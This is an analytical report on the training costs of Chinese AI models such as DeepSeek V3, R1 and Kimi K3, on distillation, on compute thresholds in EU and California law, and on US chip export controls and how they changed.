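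The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published at the height of the alarm. *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. These included about 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The servers are estimated to cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. The chip count comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, which outsiders cannot easily check, and High-Flyer also uses the chips for trading.

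These billions are consistent with DeepSeek's figure. If the operating cost covers four years of continuous use, the servers and their operation together cost about $1.45 per chip-hour. A rental price of $2 already covers V3's share of the hardware cost, so adding the $1.6 billion to the $5.6 million would count that share twice. The estimate does show that DeepSeek had far more compute for experiments than one cluster of 2,048 chips.

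### From one training run to a research budget

Companies rarely reveal how much they spend on experiments, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's share in 2024 at 9.6% of about $5 billion. In all three cases, the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

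If DeepSeek's ratio fell in the same range, the research compute behind V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because Denain and Wu had data on only three companies, with wide margins of error for each. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1 |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training run, at rental prices |
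| $25 million to $58 million | Research compute behind V3, if DeepSeek's ratio was typical |
| $1.6 billion | Servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer for all purposes, as SemiAnalysis estimated |

A laboratory that set out to invent V3's methods would need a research budget and a stock of chips like DeepSeek's. One that followed DeepSeek's published methods could skip most of the experiments, so it might pay something closer to $5.6 million. Officials could therefore use that headline figure as a reasonable guide to what an imitator might spend, though it was a poor guide to what DeepSeek had spent. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. In their data, MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not.

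Stanford's estimates of training compute costs allow a fair comparison with American models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites them as $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the FLOP. The remaining factor of a little over two presumably comes from cheaper computing.

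DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model, and Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding how many chips it had. Eight months later the company reported in *Nature* that R1 had cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 12 days of training. The figure excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also admitted using Nvidia A100s to prepare a smaller prototype.

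### Kimi K3's size, compute and price

Moonshot made no such claim about Kimi K3. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size and design but no training cost, compute or hardware. K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The closest thing to a claim of low cost is the 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2. That ratio compares two of Moonshot's own models, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much compute either one took.

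The 6 × N × D formula still gives a rough estimate if N counts only the parameters that the model activates for each token. For V3 the result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's estimate. K3's pretraining took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did, and about 1.8 × 10^25 if it used twice as many. The higher figure is not far below the estimate for GPT-4. At V3's speed per chip, 10,000 H800s would need about one month for the lower figure and two for the higher.

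Post-training and experiments could add a great deal to this estimate, but it suggests that K3 was a large training run by Chinese standards and well within reach of a company that could rent 10,000 older chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* makes a similar comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which activates 49 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as K3. DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to be cheap to run, whereas Moonshot put more emphasis on pretraining.

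K3 is not especially cheap to use either. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's R1 had a much larger discount, costing about a twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. Taboga reports that K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Running the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared.

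Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after R1 but only 4.6% after K3, when the heaviest losses were at Z.ai (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Taboga warns that other news moved markets in both periods, so these falls do not measure either model's effect. But they fit his view that R1 changed expectations about how much compute AI needs, while K3 mostly added a competitor at existing prices. Governments that treated K3 as a second DeepSeek were reacting to a different kind of surprise. K3 was unexpectedly good, but there was little evidence that Moonshot had built it cheaply.

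### The White House's allegations

On 22 July, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, an advanced chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and that it "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He accused the company of using a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale, and of switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Stan reported that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment that day.

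Kratsios was less certain about the chips than many headlines suggested. He stated access to them as fact but described training on them only as likely, and he did not say how many were involved. Buying GB300 servers would clearly break the rules. Renting them in Thailand is less clear-cut, because two months earlier export law did not yet cover Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

The public evidence on Moonshot's hardware is thin and mixed. The company had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity, which suggests it was short of chips. Moonshot also reports in its model card that it ran some of its tests on H20s instead of the H100s specified in the official set-up. But a company can have too few chips to serve millions of customers and still rent a large cluster abroad for two months. It would also have good reason not to mention banned chips in a model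 card.

The evidence for distillation is somewhat better, though not for the specific claim about Anthropic's Fable. Months before K3 appeared, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, but it was describing its own records, and a company that serves a model can see who uses it and how much. Kratsios published no comparable evidence about K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected to this and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

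Moonshot's closest thing to a public answer is its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), released on 27 July. It attributes the 2.5-fold gain to new designs and "refined training and data recipes". "Data recipes" could include text written by other companies' models, so the report neither confirms nor rules out distillation. Within days, and before anyone had tested the accusation, Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that it was raising tensions between the United States and China.

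### Telling the explanations apart

A model can look surprisingly cheap for at least five reasons. Each leaves different evidence, which may take days or years to appear.

| Source of the surprise | Evidence that would reveal it | When it appears | Policy it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | The developer's technical report, then reproduction by other laboratories | Days for a report, months for reproduction | Compute thresholds and threat assessments |
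| Copied methods | Comparison with earlier papers, or proof of a leak | Weeks for published methods, possibly never for secret ones | Security at leading laboratories |
| Distillation | The leading company's usage records | Immediately for that company, if it looks | Limits on access to leading models |
| Undisclosed or offshore chips | Sales records, data-centre records and prosecutions | Months or years | Enforcement of chip controls |
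| Below-cost pricing | Prices from other companies that host the same open model | Weeks after the weights come out | Trade and competition policy |

### New and copied methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot published enough about their designs for outsiders to trace where many of the gains came from. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many specialised blocks of parameters, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computation as a conventional model with 37 billion parameters.

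A known weakness of this design is that the model can send too many tokens to a few experts while the others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which made the model somewhat worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that affects only which tokens it receives. After every training step, the system lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. DeepSeek also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saved memory and time. Patel and colleagues note that leading American laboratories had been doing this for a while.

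K3 is a similar mixture of original and borrowed work. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces its main new component, Kimi Delta Attention, back through several published designs. Ordinary attention stores a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's version compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size record and deletes outdated associations. About three-quarters of K3's layers use it, and the rest use the memory-saving attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Another Moonshot technique, which lets each layer draw selectively on the output of earlier layers, makes training about 1.25 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, everything else contributed about a factor of two.

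All of this was public within three weeks of K3's release, long before anyone could settle the claims about Thailand. A 2.5-fold gain in a year is well below Ho's guess of tenfold, though Moonshot's figure may leave out some of the gains from post-training. Officials who already expected rapid progress therefore had little reason to change their compute thresholds.

Secret methods are harder to trace. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek may have worked out the method independently once it knew such a model was possible, or it may have heard useful hints, and the finished model would look the same in either case. Patel and colleagues thought reasoning was easy to copy because the technique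 was new and small amounts of compute still brought large gains. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, but it caused little alarm.

Leading companies also read DeepSeek's papers, so copying works in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps followers enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in the gap between open and closed models. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with something new, then the others work out what it did and catch up. A follower's release late in such a cycle will look like a major gain in efficiency even if nothing unusual has happened.

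### How far distillation can carry a follower

Unlike copied methods, distillation mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI reviewed the limited evidence on how much compute it saves. When researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, the saving in pretraining compute was more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test but only severalfold on graduate-level science questions. Savings measured on a single test exaggerate the benefit, because the model trained this way may learn that kind of problem and little else.

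Broader comparisons show smaller gains from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and they are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times but does not close it.

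The size of the student model also affects the result. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A developer therefore still needs a fairly large model of its own and the compute to train it.

Distillation that cut compute needs fourfold would shorten the lag of the earlier follower, which has a twentieth of the leader's compute, from about 16 months to 8 if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and from about 33 months to 18 if it improves threefold. Distillation could thus explain why a follower catches up half a year to a year earlier than forecast, but not why one overtakes the leader across the board, because a distilled model learns from a model that already exists.

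Distillation doesn't require much data either. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's count of more than 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 prompts in an apparent attempt to extract its reasoning. The company that serves the model can see traffic on that scale, unless the user spreads it over many accounts. The resulting model provides weaker evidence of distillation. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

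In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models, but it admits that some of the pages contained many answers those models had written. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), in Scientific American, reports that the company also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. If that is true, V3 received some of the benefit of distillation by accident. Stricter checks on who uses a model would reduce deliberate distillation but would not affect text that is already on the web.

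The leading companies could also keep their best models to themselves or limit them to chosen customers. Followers could then learn only from the models the leaders sell to the public. To teach a model to reason, developers usually have to go beyond imitation by letting it practise on tasks at large scale and rewarding it for success. That stage needs additional compute, so McGuire's claim that chip controls limit the benefit of distillation is at least partly right.

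### Hidden chips and low prices

A government can't tell from a technical report or the finished model where the chips were. Estimates like the one above for K3 show roughly how much computation a run took, but 10,000 H800s in Shanghai and a smaller number of GB300s in Thailand could do the same work. To prove which chips were used, a government would need sales records or the data centre's cooperation. The federal charges over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers are the kind of evidence that could settle the matter, but prosecutors rarely build such a case in a week. Even if Kratsios was right, that would mostly show a failure of enforcement, and it wouldn't change how much compute a model like K3 requires.

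A developer can set any price it likes, so R1's low price did not show that the model had been cheap to build, as many people assumed in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. OpenAI may have been charging a large markup on o1-preview, in which case the price gap between the two models reflected OpenAI's margin as well as DeepSeek's lower costs.

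Analysts can compare a developer's price with what other companies charge to host the same model only if its weights are open. These hosts sell at little markup, so a developer that charges far less is probably subsidising its customers or using its own chips unusually well. The comparison takes a few weeks, because hosts have to adapt their systems, and it concerns only the cost of running a model. A subsidised price could draw customers away from American companies, but it would be no reason to revise an estimate of how much compute a rival needs for training.

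## Whether training-compute thresholds still identify dangerous models

By the estimate above, Moonshot used between 9 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain Kimi K3. The European Union's threshold for a model that may pose a systemic risk is 10^25, so K3 could fall on either side of it. California's threshold is 10^26, more than five times the higher estimate. EU and California regulators could therefore disagree about whether K3 needs special scrutiny. Even if efficiency improves only threefold over the next year, a developer could then build an equally strong model below both thresholds.

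### Two laws and a rescinded rule

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators presume when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can contest this with evidence of what the model can and can't do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Commission guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classing a model as general-purpose (WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers both thresholds). The Commission can enforce these duties,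 including with fines, from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires developers to be open about safety and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law covers extreme risks, such as the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

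The third threshold, also 10^26, came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models above that level to most countries. The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The 2023 executive order is also no longer in force, so neither of these federal training-compute thresholds remains.

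The November rule limits hardware instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 H800s, the chips DeepSeek used. With that many, a company could repeat V3's final run in about five months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 years. Better methods also weaken this limit, because they let a company do more with the same chips.

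### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes C FLOP to train today, the legal threshold is T, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The ability drops below the threshold after

t = log(C / T) / log(r) years.

If C is 10^26 and T is 10^25, that is about 2.1 years when r is 3, one year when r is 10, and seven months when r is 50. The table below extends the calculation and uses V3's reported chip-hours and rental price to show who could afford the final run at each level.

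| Compute needed | H800 chips for a five-week run | Cost of the run | Reached at 3-fold a year | Reached at 10-fold a year | Reached at 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | $164 million | Today | Today | Today |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $16 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | $1.6 million | 4.2 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | $160,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 21 months |

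Only a few of the largest companies can train models at the highest level of compute. A well-funded start-up could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and a run of 10^23 FLOP is within the budget of a university department or a criminal group. These costs leave out experiments and staff, so they apply to a developer that already knows the method and has the data.

The EU's AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, came into force on 1 August 2024. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then took 10^23 by August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its line for counting a model as general-purpose. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same ability took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

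The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may not follow either path. The measured rates come mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which developers have strong commercial reasons to improve. If Millidge is right that most of the gain comes from better data, the compute needed will fall more slowly for abilities that nobody collects data for, probably including growing a pathogen. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so the compute it needs could fall nearly as fast as for coding.

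The table shows how fast the compute needed for an ability falls from a known starting point, but the starting point for dangerous abilities is also uncertain. Nobody has shown that any of them first appears at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and Hooker made this objection to the round-number thresholds. AlphaFold needed only a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the European threshold.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

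Experts who consider the 10^25 FLOP threshold out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation from Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Barnett argues that a threshold has to come down as methods improve.

Proposals to raise the threshold and proposals to lower it can both be right, because they serve different purposes. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. To keep covering only the leading developers, a regulator who started at 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have needed to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^26 two years later. To keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024, the regulator would have needed to lower it to between 10^23 and 10^24. A threshold left at 10^25 covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier and misses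 a growing number that would once have counted as dangerous.

*Article 51, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that they "reflect the state of the art", but it does not settle whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds if the aim is to catch models with a fixed ability, since such models can be trained with less compute, but keeping up with the advancing state of the art could mean raising them. The Commission would have to decide which danger it cares about before choosing a new figure.

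### Compute that the thresholds leave out

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, is the largest gap in compute thresholds. In Europe, a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. This helps when a company shrinks its own model, but less when a rival learns from the model through paid access and cannot tell how much compute went into it. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's total covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but that list does not mention a separate teacher model. Distillation can also take very little compute. By the 6 × N × D formula, training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of R1's answers takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate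 for R1.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because a company can change a model a great deal with little extra training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. If another company had done that work, it would have been far below the EU threshold, even though the work turned an ordinary model into one of the best reasoning models of its day. It would also have been below the 25% limit that BIS set in the Diffusion Rule for fine-tuning controlled models in certain overseas data centres (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text).

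The EU figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still act against a smaller change that made a model much more dangerous. If someone modifies a systemic-risk model and cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, and few people who fine-tune open models will come close to it. California's method is stricter because it adds the compute used for each change to the original total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in small steps.

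None of the three numbers includes the compute used when people run a model. Scher and Thiergart use pretraining compute as a rough proxy for risk but expect that governments may later have to look at inference and post-training. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so K3 uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. If a user had K3 reason about one problem for a billion tokens, that would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or a fifty-thousandth of the European threshold. A model's abilities could therefore improve greatly without any visible change in the number the law depends on.

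Regulators also rely on developers' own reports for most of this. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical check on reported compute, so a developer could split a run across several data centres and report only part of it. European developers must at least record how they estimated compute, whether by tracking chips or by calculating from the model's design. Outsiders can repeat the calculation if the developer publishes the design and the amount of training text. This works well for V3 but less well for K3, because Moonshot's token count is a guess.

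### Training, running and obtaining K3

Thresholds measure only the compute used in training. That may be enough for a closed model, because few people can train one and the developer controls who uses it. K3 is open-weight, so the compute needed to train it, the compute needed to run it and the difficulty of obtaining it are separate questions.

Training K3 probably took the equivalent of 10,000 H800s for one to two months, which only a large company or a government could arrange. Running it takes far less hardware, but a private copy still needs at least two of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, more than an ordinary user owns. Getting a copy costs almost nothing because Moonshot put the weights online.

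A malicious user can avoid the cost of servers by paying a company that hosts the model. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the billion tokens in the example above would cost $15,000. But a host can watch for abuse and refuse service, so an attacker who needs secrecy has to run the model on private servers. K3's size is an obstacle to doing that, at least until somebody distils it into a smaller model.

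A threshold on training compute could have affected K3 only before Moonshot published the weights. After that, the relevant compute is the amount needed to run the model, which may be 16 or 24 chips. Barnett wants governments to act before training mainly because models can run on clusters that small.

### The threshold as a first filter

Threshold supporters such as Heim and Koessler can accept nearly all of these objections, because they use compute only to choose which models to test. According to DAC Beachcroft, the Commission's guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now.

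The strongest argument for a compute threshold is timing. Training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the EU guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers therefore know before a run starts whether it will cross the threshold, and must tell the Commission while there is still time to agree on tests and safeguards.

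The filter also places little burden on developers, who can contest the presumption if a model turns out to be harmless, so catching too many models only adds some paperwork and testing. The newest leading models are still well above the European threshold. OpenAI crossed it in 2023, and if the compute used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months, those runs are now well above 10^26 operations as well.

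Models below the threshold are a harder problem, since the Commission can designate one only if it has a reason to look. K3 was hard to miss, but a laboratory that quietly released a weaker model with one dangerous skill might attract no attention. The threshold is therefore good at identifying the developer that will first reach a new dangerous ability, but it does little to identify who else has that ability once it becomes cheap to develop.

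This weakness would matter somewhat less if cloud companies also reported their largest customers. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and Ansari takes that requirement as evidence that such reporting is workable. Customer reports would also miss a training run on a small cluster, but regulators could use them to check what developers tell them.

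### Who can change the numbers, and how quickly

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, with an exemption tied to open models |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Rescinded, never enforced |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature | BIS |
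| Likely time to change it | Several months after a decision | About a year | Weeks in principle, 18 months in practice |

The Commission has the simplest power, which is to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act. It adopts such an act on its own authority, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can change its guidelines even faster. A working paper from early 2025 suggested 10^22 FLOP as the test for a general-purpose model, and by July the Commission had settled on 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. But the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disregard them.

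Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. If lawmakers passed a change recommended in January and the governor signed it, it would normally take effect a year later. Because the department must keep the term "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier, its reviews will tend to raise the compute threshold. They would not help the state keep track of an ability that developers can now achieve with less compute.

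Even an annual review that took effect immediately would be too slow to keep a training-compute threshold accurate to within a factor of two. The regulator would have to revise the threshold every 7.6 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and every 3.6 months if it improved tenfold. The legislature could instead write an annual reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the rate. If it cut the threshold tenfold a year and efficiency improved only threefold, the threshold would be 11 times too low after two years, and the law would cover many harmless models.

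Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS did not control the weights of open models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its developer had used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption would have expanded automatically each time somebody released a stronger open model. This makes sense for export controls, since there is little point in stopping a company from exporting a model that is no better than one anyone can download for free.

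The exemption makes less sense as a guide to danger. It would have freed more closed models because comparable open models were spreading without any control. BIS would also have had to decide which open model was the most powerful, even though models are good at different things. If BIS had ranked models by general ability, an American closed model slightly weaker than K3 overall but much better at hacking would have become free to export the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

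The rule's history also shows how long a formal change can take in Washington. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS had meanwhile sent the White House a related rule for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came 18 months after the announcement. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls about fivefold if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 32-fold if it improves tenfold. An agency can stop applying an outdated threshold immediately, but companies can't plan around a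 replacement until the agency writes one.

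## Whether chip controls still slow an efficient rival

The United States introduced its main chip controls in October 2022 and has changed them at least seven times since. The changes rarely followed the release of a surprising model. More often, officials were closing a gap that companies had found or reversing an earlier decision. A strong Chinese model may therefore show only which gaps were open during its training.

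| Date | Change | What prompted it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling A100 and H100 chips to China | Fear of military use | None |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's altered chips | 10 months after officials understood the problem |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Risk of use in supercomputers, and possibly R1 | Under 3 months after R1 |
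| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Protests from industry and allies | 4 months after BIS issued it |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade talks and lobbying | 3 months after the restriction |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | President Trump's agreement to allow them | 5 weeks |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese firms abroad | Questions from exporters | About a year |
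| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms | Kimi K3, after earlier attempts stalled | 4 months after K3 |

### Chips that Nvidia could alter

The October 2022 rule set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Government sources told CSIS that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip within the limits.

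The officials who set the export limit on chips' connection speed did not know how easily Nvidia could alter a finished chip. Nvidia builds spare capacity into its chips and can blow tiny electrical fuses to switch off a faulty part. By blowing fuses on A100s, it slowed their connections to below the limit and left their processing power intact. It sold the altered chips in China as the A800. The H800 required minor re-engineering, which was far less work than a new design.

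Officials had understood the problem by December 2022, according to CSIS, but BIS did not change the limits until October 2023. The new limits took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, though not all of that was for AI chips. There was almost no large-scale smuggling, because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones.

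DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 13 months after the ban on H800s took effect. A new ban on such chips in response to V3 would therefore have duplicated an existing rule. Buyers keep the chips they got before officials closed a gap in the controls, and can use them to train strong models long afterward.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia designed the H20, its next chip for China, to meet the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there, citing the risk that buyers would use H20s in Chinese supercomputers. This came less than three months after R1, and American officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since the week of the DeepSeek alarm, so R1 may have contributed to the decision. But three months later, in July, the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to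 give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The withdrawal was unrelated to any AI model. At the same time, BIS announced three measures to strengthen the controls, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

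In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls again. It had previously presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell China a chip as powerful as the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that met certain conditions. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and that sales of a product to China would not exceed half of its sales to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

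BIS said it was acting to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would help keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This reasoning concerns the supply of chips and does not depend on how much Chinese developers can do with each one. If efficiency had improved tenfold over the previous year, a Chinese laboratory could have done ten times as much with an H200 as it could a year earlier, but the conditions would have been the same.

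Under the January rule, BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies operating outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one it owned in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad in November 2023, and the Diffusion Rule then moved it to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether the restriction still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS answered that the restriction was older than the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity.

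Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences for 18 months. Trump officials dispute that there was ever a gap. Eighteen months is probably too long, since only about a year passed between the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and BIS's guidance. It is unclear how many companies took advantage of the confusion. But BIS took a year to settle a question that it could answer in a few pages, and the problem could be seen without a surprising new model from a rival.

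### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can pay to use one in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

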